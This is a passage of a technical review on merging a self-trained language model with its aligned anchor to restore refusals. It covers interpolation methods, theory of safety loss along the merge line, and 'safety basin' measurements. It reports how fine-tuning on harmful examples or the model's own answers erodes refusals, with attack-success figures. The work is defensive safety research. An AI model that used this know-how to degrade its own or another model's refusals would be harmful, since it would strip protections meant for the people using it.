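The halfway mix scored higher than both models on both measures. The share of the gain it kept, G, was 1.06, and the share of the loss it recovered, R, was 1.73, using accuracy on changed images instead of ASR. On these test sets, accuracy at every λ was on or above the straight line between the two endpoints, so G was at least λ and R was at least 1 − λ.

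Two runs with learning rates a factor of ten apart differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on changed images. A developer who checked only ImageNet would have missed the larger gap, just as one who checked only mathematics scores would have missed the lost refusals in recursive self-distillation. Adjusting the learning rate, stopping earlier and penalising distance from the original weights all performed worse than the best mixes. Only another form of weight averaging, a running average taken during training, came close.

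The researchers attribute this to each model being more confident where it was more accurate. They studied a simpler version of the method that fine-tunes only the last layer, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. When the two models disagreed, the averaged output usually matched the original CLIP on changed images and the fine-tuned model on ordinary photographs. Refusals may not work this way, because a self-trained model could be very confident when it complies with harmful requests. The aligned model would then need a large share of the mix to outweigh it.

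The researchers recommended λ = 0.5 when nothing else is known about the task. However, *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) used a different fine-tuning method and found that intermediate values were no longer close to the best, possibly because the fine-tuned weights had left the original basin. All of the WiSE-FT experiments used image classifiers, and in each of them the lost ability and the new one were versions of the same task, so they had much more in common than refusing a request and solving an equation do.

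### Task arithmetic

Ilharco and colleagues went beyond interpolation by doing arithmetic with task vectors. With θ₀ for the starting weights and τ for a task vector, they tried three operations:

- Addition, θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂), to give one model two skills.
- Negation, θ₀ − λτ, to remove a skill or habit.
- Analogy, θ₀ + λ(τ_C + τ_B − τ_A), to approximate a vector for a task that has little or no training data.

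Negation follows the same line as interpolation but continues past the starting model, to values of λ below zero.

Adding the vectors for pairs of image tasks produced models that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. A model combining all eight tasks kept 91.2%. In a test of analogy, the researchers combined labelled Amazon reviews with unlabelled text from Amazon and Yelp to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. A small T5 language model reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% after training on the Amazon labels alone and 91.1% after training on Yelp labels.

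The toxicity experiment is the most relevant to safety. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic internet comments, which made it much more toxic, and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They sampled 1,000 outputs from each model and counted the toxic ones with an automatic classifier. They checked general ability using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

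| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtracting the vector removed five-sixths of the toxic outputs and did little other harm to the model. The model trained to be bad at predicting toxic comments produced no toxic outputs, but only because it could no longer write coherent text. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size.

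The result has not fully held for a larger model. In tests on Llama-2-7B, *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain subtraction could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to components that the toxic task vector shares with other tasks. Subtracting only the part unique to toxicity worked better.

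This problem is harder in self-training. GPT-2's toxic vector came only from training on toxic comments, but a self-trained model's single task vector contains both the new skill and the damage to its refusals, so reducing λ shrinks both. Later work on "safety vectors" tries to separate the two.

### SLERP, TIES and DARE

SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, comes from a 1985 paper on computer animation. It follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

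SLERP(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) θ_anchor + sin(λΩ) θ_trained] ÷ sin Ω

Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights. When Ω is small, as expected after light fine-tuning, the arc and the line nearly coincide.

TIES, from 2023, resolves conflicts between several task vectors. It sets the smallest changes in each vector to zero, determines whether the remaining changes to each weight are mainly increases or decreases, and averages only the changes in that direction. With one trained model and its starting model there are no conflicts, so TIES only drops the small changes and scales the rest.

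DARE, from 2024, sets a random fraction p of the weight changes in a task vector to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. The sparser vectors interfere less with each other when a developer combines several. DARE keeps the expected change to each weight the same, so a developer still has to choose λ.

### The alignment tax

Lin and colleagues applied weight averaging to alignment training in 2023. They wanted to reduce the "alignment tax", the loss of earlier skills during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They taught OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then trained it with a best-of-*n* loop to give more helpful and harmless answers. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension got worse.

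Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between reward and retained skill than nearly every other remedy tested. These included early stopping, LoRA, penalties for moving away from the starting weights, and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. On two of three benchmarks, averaging also did better than mixing pretraining data back in, even when that data was up to four times the size of the RLHF dataset.

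The trade-off varied with depth. The researchers divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, keeping the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the older skills. The researchers suggest that these layers hold basic features, such as representations of words, that help with every task.

They then gave each of the three blocks its own interpolation weight, choosing the values that produced the highest reward for a fixed average. This consistently beat using a single λ. Dividing the model into six or nine blocks was slightly worse than three, probably because the extra interpolation weights let the method overfit to the reward. The gains were modest on a larger model, Zephyr-7B-β, where the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference model's rose from 8.10% to 9.32% and the reading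 comprehension score rose from 37.47 to 38.93.

In this experiment, averaging restores lost skills from the anchor and keeps alignment from the trained model. After self-training, it would have to restore safety from the anchor and keep skills from the trained model. Although the formula is the same, recovering translation ability does not show that refusals would recover as easily. The reward also combined helpfulness with harmlessness, so it cannot be used to determine what happened to refusals.

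Lin and colleagues recommended λ = 0.2, which reduced the alignment tax without hurting alignment performance. By their formula, only a fifth of the mix came from the model after RLHF. If the effects of RLHF persist at that proportion, the effects of self-training might too, including a greater willingness to answer harmful requests. A merge would then have to be mostly the aligned model to restore its refusals. WARP, a later method, moved averaging inside the RLHF loop.

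### Merging at scale and during pretraining

Recent tests on larger language models have produced smaller gains than the early image experiments did. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They merged random subsets using six methods and tested the merged models on 16 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

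Only plain task arithmetic reliably improved on the original model, and it needed several models to do so. Merges of two versions beat the original only 49% of the time, while merges of six or more always did. With all 12, average accuracy rose by only about 1%. TIES scored close to the original. Two newer methods, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, adjust the main directions of change in each weight matrix. With 12 models, they lowered accuracy by about 2.4% and 5.4% respectively, and moved the weights much further from the original.

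Merging several specialist models can fail. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) merged 25 groups of models trained with LoRA on different tasks. In two-thirds of the groups, the worst performance loss was above 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original models.

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) links such failures to disagreement between task vectors. If one specialist changes a weight by +3 and another by −1, the average change is 1. Averaging therefore reduces the mean squared change from 5 to 1, and the difference of 4 is the variance of the two changes. The researchers turned this variance into a warning score that developers can calculate before merging. Across 22 merges, only destructive ones exceeded the score's threshold.

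Their repair method, PRISM, averages the task vectors and then shrinks the changes in each layer, more strongly where the specialists disagree. For all five merges above the threshold, it restored performance to roughly the level of the shared starting model, whereas plain averaging had left them at least 14.4 points below it. PRISM therefore prevents damage but does not preserve what the specialists learned. A self-trained model merged with its own starting model has only one task vector, so it avoids this kind of conflict, but a loop that combines several self-trained models could still encounter it.

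Averaging also helps during pretraining, but mainly in the earlier stages. Curci and colleagues merged 15 successive checkpoints of a model with about 2 billion parameters. While the learning rate was constant, this raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 1.8 points. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and once it had been lowered, the same merges gained only 0.1 to 0.5 points. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the gain was 1.0 to 1.4 points earlier in training and zero at the end.

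The likely reason is that late checkpoints are too similar to one another. The distance between checkpoints correlated strongly with the gain from merging them (r = 0.925). In most cases, adding random noise to the late checkpoints, or merging them with TIES or SLERP, recovered at most a few tenths of a point. But more distance does not always help. The available checkpoints of SmolLM3 were about 94 billion tokens apart, and merging its late ones lowered accuracy by up to 1.4 points.

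Curci and colleagues also averaged the weights of a model that had finished training at a falling learning rate with those of a version that had kept the high rate. The two models had accuracies of 53.7% and 52.0%. The merged model reached 53.4%, above the midpoint of 52.85%.

Merging with an aligned anchor may still restore refusals, even though averaging checkpoints late in pretraining brings only small gains. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints mostly smooths out random variation between them, and little of that variation remains once the learning rate is low. Restoring refusals depends on the difference between the self-trained model and the aligned one, which builds up throughout self-training and remains when the learning rate falls.

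## What theory predicts between two models

How much of that difference a merge should keep depends on how safety and skill change along the line between the two models. A simple calculation suggests that the halfway mix could keep three-quarters of the new skill with only a quarter of the safety loss. The calculation works best when the two models are close together, but repeated self-training moves them apart.

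### The quadratic argument

Suppose the aligned model sits at a minimum of safety loss, such as the average negative log-probability it gives to suitable refusals. The slope is zero at a minimum, so a small step in any direction costs almost nothing, and the loss then grows with the square of the distance. Along the interpolation line,

L_safe(λ) ≈ L_safe(0) + ½hλ²

where h is the curvature of the safety loss in the direction of the task vector. Suppose also that the self-trained model sits at a minimum of task loss. The same reasoning applies from the other end of the line:

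L_task(λ) ≈ L_task(1) + ½k(1 − λ)²

The curvatures h and k cancel when the losses are expressed as shares. The merge keeps a share G = 1 − (1 − λ)² of the skill gain. It incurs a share λ² of the safety loss, so the share it avoids is R = 1 − λ². The table illustrates these formulas and contains no measured data.

| λ | Skill gain kept | Safety cost incurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 6% |
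| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 56% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The sum G + R equals 1 + 2λ(1 − λ), which peaks at 1.5 for the halfway mix (λ = 1/2). If skill were traded one-for-one for safety, the sum would be 1.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) contains an early form of this argument. As a model moves away from its starting point, the KL divergence between its outputs and the original ones at first grows with the square of the distance moved. Reward at first grows in proportion to the distance, because the starting model had not been optimised for that reward. Reward should therefore rise in proportion to the square root of the divergence, and the training runs roughly matched this prediction. This supports the argument for small steps, but not for the whole distance between two models.

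### What breaks the quadratic argument

An aligned model may not be at a minimum of safety loss, because developers also train it to be helpful, and the compromise can leave the safety loss with a nonzero slope. If a linear term accounted for half of the full increase in safety loss, the halfway mix would have 37.5% of that increase instead of 25%. There is no reason to expect a pretrained anchor to be near a safety minimum, and a moving anchor that has already lost some refusals has probably moved away from one.

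The skill formula has a similar weakness, because developers often stop training before the task loss reaches its minimum. If the loss were still falling in a straight line at λ = 1, the halfway mix would keep only half of the gain.

Training can also overshoot. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), which studies how to remove selected knowledge from language models, treats the error on an evaluation as a quadratic along the line from the original model to the trained one. If training overshoots, the error falls and then rises again along this line, even though the training loss may keep falling. If the error were lowest at λ = 0.8, the halfway mix would keep 92% of the trained model's gain, and the mix at 0.8 would gain 7% more than the trained model. A self-training loop could overshoot when its filter or reward no longer tracks the skill the developer wants.

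Both formulas also assume that curvature is constant along the whole line. This is reasonable over a short distance, but over a longer one the cubic and higher terms that the approximation drops can become larger than the quadratic term.

Even where the approximation holds, the straight line between the two models may not contain the best compromises between safety and task performance. It does if the two losses have the same shape, because the minimum of any weighted sum of them then lies on the line. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) gives a theorem for a more general case and applies it to models that generate motion. If both rewards are smooth and strongly concave near the fine-tuned models, a mix of the models falls short of the best trade-off by a limited amount. Strong concavity means that the reward curves downwards at some minimum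 rate in every direction. This is a demanding condition for a language model, because most directions in weight space seem to have almost no effect on safety.

Moving along the straight line between two models can miss a better combination of their weights. Suppose a model has two weights and self-training changes both by 1, with the first affecting only safety and the second only skill. The halfway mix still keeps 75% of the skill gain and 25% of the safety loss, as in the table. Restoring the first weight and leaving the second alone would keep all of the skill gain with no loss of safety. This is the idea behind merging only chosen directions or layers.

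### How gradual change can look abrupt

The quadratic argument applies to losses, but developers usually measure ASR. As in the earlier toy model, each request has its own threshold, so ASR can jump even when the underlying quantities change smoothly.

Define a request's refusal margin as the log-probability of a refusing opening minus that of a compliant one. A model that always picks the likelier opening refuses as long as the margin is above zero. If the margin m falls linearly along the line, the request flips at

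λ_flip = m(0) ÷ [m(0) − m(1)]

Suppose five requests have margins that start at 3, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 9, and all fall by 10 between the anchor and the trained checkpoint. They flip at λ = 0.30, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.90. Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, ASR rises from 20% to 80%, while the average margin falls only from 1 to −1, a fifth of its total fall.

This is compatible with a small increase in safety loss at the halfway point. If the model has only the two openings to choose from, the loss on the request that starts with a margin of 6 is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.002 at the anchor, 0.31 at the halfway point and 4.0 at the trained checkpoint. Only 8% of the increase has occurred by the halfway point, but the margin reaches zero just 0.1 further along the line, and beyond that the model no longer refuses.

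Real tests would show a smoother curve than the five requests do, because a benchmark has hundreds of requests and a model that samples its answers sometimes complies before the margin reaches zero. At a margin of 1, it would produce the compliant opening 27% of the time.

Experiments also show the difference between the two kinds of measure. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. As the noise grew, scores based on the likelihood of answers changed smoothly, whereas scores that marked each answer right or wrong stayed flat within a basin and then collapsed.

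They argue that thresholds are only part of the explanation. In one example, they asked nine noisy copies of the model for help hacking a government database, always choosing the most likely next token. Every copy refused, but the wording varied, so the noise was large enough to change individual tokens. However, this does not rule out a threshold. The example may only show that the margin between refusing and complying is wider than the margin between two ways of refusing.

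### A limit based on distance

The quadratic argument gives an approximation, which can be too optimistic. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove an upper limit on the damage. They study a model that learns a new task as well as it can while staying within distance r of the aligned model. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights.

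Their safety gap is the average negative log-probability of the desired safe answers, minus the lowest value that any model could reach. They assume that within the radius, this average changes by at most L_s per unit of distance, a condition called local Lipschitz continuity. It follows that

safety gap ≤ safety gap of the aligned model + L_s r

The proof does not depend on how the model reached its weights, so it also covers merged models. A mix lies at a distance of λ‖τ‖ from the aligned model, where ‖τ‖ is the length of the task vector, so it can widen the gap by at most L_s λ‖τ‖. Halving λ halves this limit, whether or not the aligned model is at a safety minimum. If it is, the quadratic argument applies, and halving λ should cut the damage to a quarter.

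A second theorem concerns skill. Let g be the gradient of the task loss at the aligned model, and assume that the loss curves upwards by at most L_f within the radius. The best model within the radius then lowers the task loss by at least

‖g‖² ÷ 2L_f

The proof takes a single gradient step of size 1/L_f, which stays within the radius r only if r is at least ‖g‖/L_f. The theorem omits this condition, so as stated it implies a fixed improvement even when r is close to zero. When r is smaller than ‖g‖/L_f, the same reasoning guarantees an improvement of only ‖g‖r − ½L_f r².

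This skill guarantee applies to the best model within the radius and does not extend to merging. A merge scales back the changes in a model trained without any such limit, so there may be a better model at the same distance as the merged one.

Chen, Shen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B by penalising distance from the aligned model during fine-tuning. A stronger penalty kept the alignment loss lower. It also restricted learning more than mixing alignment data into the training, the alternative they tested. But their "safety" data was Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers by GPT-4. The experiment therefore measured how well the model retained ordinary instruction training, not whether it still refused harmful requests.

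For self-training, the limit holds at any distance as long as L_s covers the whole region. But nobody has measured L_s for refusals, and enlarging the region can raise its value but never lower it. Each round that moves the model further away raises the limit, whether or not safety has changed. At some distance, the limit no longer rules out a complete loss of refusals, which makes it useless.

### Why random overlap predicts too little damage

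The Lipschitz limit treats every direction as equally dangerous. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study which directions do the damage. They measure a safety skill by the average log-probability of ideal answers and assume that the aligned model already gives those answers with ideal probabilities. The loss of safety then equals the KL divergence between the aligned and fine-tuned models on safety prompts. For a small weight change Δθ, it is approximately

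½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a weight change in each direction affects answer probabilities. In a merge, Δθ = λτ, so the formula gives the λ² factor in the quadratic argument.

An appendix replaces the assumption of ideal probabilities with a weaker one, that the damage is at least this large, up to a cubic error. This lower bound is enough to prove that fine-tuning causes damage, but the case for merging needs an upper bound.

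A popular argument holds that harmless fine-tuning should hardly affect safety. If safety depends on a few directions among billions, an unrelated update will almost certainly miss them. Springer and colleagues make this precise for a random update of length η in a model with n weights. The expected damage is

η² Tr(F) ÷ 2n

where Tr(F) is the total curvature over all directions. If d directions matter, about d/n of the squared length of a random update falls in them. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 7 billion weights, for example, that would be one part in 7 million.

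Real fine-tuning does much more damage than this. Springer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps on ordinary instructions. In their own tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. After full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B's average rating rose from 1.24 to 3.42. Llama-3.2-3B's rating rose only from 1.11 to 1.38 after training on the same problems, but its learning rate was half as high.

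Their explanation is that updates are not random and that the training path bends. They call the combination of three properties the alignment instability condition:

- Safety is sensitive to a small number of directions, in which F has high curvature.
- The first update almost entirely misses these directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss turns later updates towards them, with a strength of at least γ.

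With g for the gradient of the new task's loss at the start and t for training time, the weights move by

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½t² (∇g)g

The first term produces almost no movement in the sensitive directions. The second term, which describes how the gradient changes, does produce movement there, and it grows as t². Damage grows with the square of that movement, and therefore as t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues conclude that a collapse that looks sudden may follow a smooth quartic curve.

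The proof has a gap. The error in the Fisher formula can be as large as the cube of the total movement, which grows in proportion to t. The error can therefore be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training, when the theorem is supposed to apply. A tighter estimate of the error might repair the proof, but for now the quartic law is a plausible hypothesis.

The experiments support only part of the theory. F, estimated from 100 safe answers, did have a few dominant directions. An "overlap score", which measures how much a finished update moves in those directions, separated most harmful from harmless datasets after full fine-tuning, but did not clearly separate them after LoRA. The experiments did not measure γ or follow damage over time to check for a t⁴ curve, and the researchers describe the necessary second-order calculations as requiring too much computation. Llama's harmfulness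 score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either mathematics or dialogue summaries, which contradicts the researchers' statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

If the quartic law did hold, early stopping could be better than merging. A halfway merge halves the movement in the sensitive directions, which reduces the damage to a quarter. Stopping at half the training time would reduce that movement to a quarter and the damage to a sixteenth, because the training path enters the sensitive directions late, while the straight line to its endpoint moves into them from the start. Early in training, when skill is still rising steadily, either method would keep about half of the skill gain. Early stopping could lose its advantage later in training, because skill levels off near the task optimum and a merge might then keep 75% of the gain. Springer and colleagues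 do not test merging, so this comparison rests only on their formulas.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) studies the reverse problem of adding safety to a reasoning model, and the number of directions an ability occupies matters there too. In its theory, full fine-tuning reaches the optimum for the new task but overwrites the old solution. LoRA does less damage when the old ability is spread over many dimensions, as reasoning plausibly is. In self-training, the old ability is refusal, which is much easier to damage than reasoning if it depends on only a few directions.

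### A guarantee for every direction

Chen, Wei and colleagues derive a limit that doesn't depend on where training goes. It uses randomised smoothing, a technique that others had developed to protect classifiers against manipulated inputs. Instead of testing one model, they consider the average safety score over many copies, each with random noise added to its weights. The noise z has a standard deviation of σ per weight. If p is the average score of the noisy copies of the aligned model, then after any training

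average score ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖θ_trained − θ_aligned‖ ÷ σ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Each set of noisy copies forms a cloud around its model. If the two models are much closer together than σ, the clouds nearly coincide, so the average scores of the two sets cannot differ by much. The proof does not require a smooth safety score or an aligned model at a safety minimum. But it applies only to the noisy copies, so a developer would have to add noise to the merged model to benefit from it.

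The guarantee covers a very small region, whose radius Chen, Wei and colleagues give as 0.01. They also list the distances that actual training covered. The last column of the table shows 0.01 divided by each distance, which is the largest λ that would bring a merged model inside the region.

| Training | Distance | Largest λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B on harmful AdvBench examples | 0.071 | 0.14 |
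| Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca instructions, low learning rate | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca instructions, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 0.003 |
| Between the Base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B | 25.98 | 0.0004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its DeepSeek-distilled version | 358.99 | 0.00003 |

In the third row, the merged model would be 99.7% anchor. It would keep about 0.6% of what it had learned, according to the quadratic formula.

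Even the radius of 0.01 is uncertain, because the paper gives two values of σ for the same example. With p = 0.9, the formula guarantees an average safety score of 83% at that distance if σ = 0.03, but only 2% if σ = 0.003. With either value, the Alpaca runs end so far away that the guaranteed score is practically zero.

A model can remain safe even when the guarantee is zero, because the guarantee allows for the worst possible direction and most directions are much less harmful. Random noise with a total length of about 251 left the average safety score of Qwen2.5-7B above 90%. As a more practical rule, Chen, Wei and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data does no more harm than random noise of the same length, and so preserves safety inside the basin.

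By that rule, most of the listed training would be harmless. But the distilled reasoning model lies beyond 251, although the paper describes fine-tuning as always staying inside the basin. Direction also mattered in the paper's tests. Safety fell faster along the direction of training on Alpaca than along random directions, and faster still along the direction of training on harmful examples.

The rule is doubtful for self-training. In the recursive self-distillation runs, training that began with a model's own safe answers raised compliance with harmful requests to more than 90%, even though such answers might seem as close to the model's original behaviour as training data can be. If the weights stayed within a distance of 251, these runs would contradict a rule based only on familiar data and distance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not report how far the weights moved, so whether the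 runs contradict the rule is unknown.

### After many rounds

With any fixed λ, the merged model can move further from the anchor as self-training continues. After one round, λ = 0.25 might keep the merged model close to the anchor, but if later rounds keep pushing in the same direction, a quarter of the total change could be larger than the entire change from the first round.

To illustrate how this could affect ASR, suppose that refusal margins at the anchor are normally distributed across requests, with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Self-training lowers every margin by the same amount, first by 8 and, after many more rounds, by 20.

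| | Margins lowered by 8 | Margins lowered by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| ASR reaches 10% | λ = 0.34 | λ = 0.14 |
| ASR reaches 50% | λ = 0.50 | λ = 0.20 |
| ASR reaches 90% | λ = 0.66 | λ = 0.26 |
| ASR at λ = 0.25 | 2% | 84% |

The same λ that restored nearly all refusals after the shorter run restores few after the longer one. ASR also changes over a smaller range of λ, so the change looks more abrupt even though the margins are as spread out as before. A developer who reused an old λ could therefore miss a large loss of safety.

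Successive rounds may push a model in different directions, and models differ in how they respond. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) fine-tuned models on several tasks in sequence. Measured forgetting stayed at or below 3% for Qwen2.5-7B under every method. For Qwen3-4B, it was 18–20% under most methods and 4.3% when the researchers trained on examples with moderate gradients. The paper suggests that examples with large gradients cause forgetting and a loss of safety because they can push a model out of its safety basin. These were ordinary training tasks, so the figures do not predict how a self-training loop would behave.

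Larger models might tolerate larger changes to their weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that the basin of Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7B model. They also cite theory in which the weight change needed to learn a task shrinks towards zero as a network becomes infinitely wide, though they acknowledge that current models are not yet in that regime. But in the self-distillation results, larger Qwen3 models generally lost more safety than smaller ones, so a wider basin for random noise evidently does not guarantee protection from a particular kind of training.

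After a given round, a developer can check whether the quadratic argument still applies by measuring the average negative log-probability of suitable refusals at λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If it does, the increases from the anchor should be in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16. A ratio closer to 1 : 2 : 4 would mean the anchor is not at a safety minimum along this line. If the ratio fits neither pattern, the approximation probably no longer holds, and the developer would have to choose λ by testing refusals directly.

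## Safety measured along the interpolation path

Researchers have tested refusals at several values of λ in a number of models. As the weights move away from an aligned model, refusals usually hold steady for some distance and then fail quickly. Toxicity scores, by contrast, worsened almost as soon as a merge moved away from the aligned model, while broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training faded steadily. None of these experiments used a self-trained model.

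### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, made the first map of this sort. They began with four aligned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna families. For each model they drew a random direction d in weight space and rescaled it so that, in every layer, it was as long as the layer's own weights. They then measured

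f(α) = ASR(θ_aligned + αd)

where α = 0.1 changes each layer by a tenth of its length. They took 20 steps along each axis and tested every resulting model on the first 80 harmful requests in AdvBench. A keyword detector searched the answers for phrases typical of a refusal and counted any answer without one as a successful attack.

ASR stayed at its original low level close to each aligned model, but further out it rose so steeply that the researchers compared it to a step function. They called the flat region a "safety basin". They found the same shape with a second set of requests and with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model than for the 7-billion-parameter one.

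The grid was coarse, though. If the 20 steps ran from α = −0.5 to 0.5, neighbouring models differed in each layer by 5% of the norm of that layer's weights, so a smooth rise between two of them would look like a jump.

Peng and colleagues contrast this with skill, which they say peaks at the aligned model and declines gradually. They tested skill on only three school and university subjects, with one model and one random direction, and on two of the subjects the best score was not at the aligned model. If safety did stay flat up to the edge of the basin while skill changed steadily, a developer could choose a λ just inside the edge and keep all of the safety and much of the new skill.

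Chen, Wei and colleagues found basins for skills too. In 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming also stayed flat and then collapsed. The programming basin was narrower than the safety basin in Llama and Qwen, whereas in Mistral the safety basin was much narrower than the general-ability basin. Flat regions are therefore probably not unique to safety, and their width has to be measured for each model.

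Peng and colleagues also interpolated linearly between the pretrained Llama-2-7B and its chat version. The attack success rate (ASR) was much lower at the chat end. With the chat model's own prompt format, ASR was also flat near that end, so mixing in a small share of the pretrained weights did little harm on this test. The flatness surprised them because others had broken the same model's refusals with a handful of training examples, which suggested that small changes to its weights could sharply reduce its safety.

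The map that comes closest to a merge covers a plane through three models: the original chat model, a copy fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, and a copy fine-tuned on the same examples together with 100 safe ones. Fine-tuning all the weights on the harmful examples alone raised the attack success rate (ASR) on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests from 0.2% to 95.4%. Using only ten harmful examples raised it to 85.2%. Checkpoints saved after each of the five passes through the 100 harmful examples show the model moving further from the original and eventually leaving the basin. The model trained on both kinds of example stayed inside the basin, with an ASR of 0.2%.

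Merging the harmful model with the original would move it along a line on this plane, and enough of the original would bring it back inside the basin. The plot does not show how much of the original would be needed after self-training, where the data is not openly harmful and the weights may move in another direction. It also flattens the training path onto a plane, so a checkpoint's position on the plot does not fully determine its ASR.

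### The VISAGE score

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues proposed a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − ASR), for α between −0.5 and 0.5

The score excludes any point where ASR has reached 100% and is averaged over three random directions. Higher scores are better. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.32. Vicuna-7B v1.5 scored 73.26 in one of the paper's tables and 77.37 in another.

They propose that a higher score predicts less damage from later fine-tuning, but the evidence is thin. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama-2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. This is the predicted order, but it compares only two models, and both had lost nearly all their refusals.

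Because VISAGE leaves out the points of complete failure, the score can also fail to reflect a basin's width, which is what matters for choosing λ. Suppose two models both have an ASR of 0% inside their basins and 100% outside. If one basin ends at α = 0.1 and the other at α = 0.4, both models still score 100. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the score is closer to an average depth, and list measuring width as future work.

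The score also depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1's score fell from 74.11 to 20.78 without its default system prompt. A developer who tests merges only with a protective system prompt could therefore find a deep basin that disappears when someone else runs the model without that prompt.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* tracks drift with VISAGE, a safety score averaged over 100 random directions in weight space, and defines drift as the fall in that score since training began. This might reveal a weakening safety basin before ordinary refusal tests do. But training does not move the weights in random directions, and sampling more random directions cannot correct for that.

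### Random directions and training directions

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen, Wei and colleagues showed with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave AdvBench safety unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. They then used gradients to search for the most damaging direction. The models had already lost all the abilities tested at the smallest step plotted along that direction.

Fine-tuning directions lie between these extremes. Moving the weights in the direction of ten training steps on harmful examples made safety collapse early along the path, while general knowledge, mathematics and programming held up. The model had quickly learned to begin its answers with a phrase like "Sure, here is".

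Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, describe the region around an aligned model as a "narrow safety basin". They define the alignment direction as the aligned weights minus the unaligned ones. In their map of Llama-2, safety remained intact after large movements along this direction but declined quickly along directions produced by training on harmful data. This tolerance must have a limit, since moving far enough backwards along the alignment direction leads to the unaligned model.

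They also report that harmful training moves the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and they take the smaller value as a sign that alignment has given the landscape a special structure. The comparison is hard to interpret because the random baseline is hundreds of times larger than expected. Peng and colleagues give a formula under which two random directions in a space of 7 billion weights should have a typical similarity of about 0.00001.

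The uneven shape of the basin matters more for merging than those similarities. A merge with a single λ stays on one line, so width in every other direction doesn't help. The important distance is how far the model can move along that line before it reaches the basin's edge, which can be measured only by testing models on the line.

### Moving beyond a safety-tuned model

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) interpolates between a model trained to follow instructions, which is the anchor, and the same model after safety training, which is the trained checkpoint. It also goes past λ = 1, which exaggerates the effect of the safety training.

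Most of the experiments used a small Transformer and an artificial language. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on, to mimic the way "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but dangerous with "bomb". Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe combinations with a special empty token. The researchers compared three training methods: supervised examples, direct preference optimisation, and unlearning, which also trains the model away from the unsafe answer.

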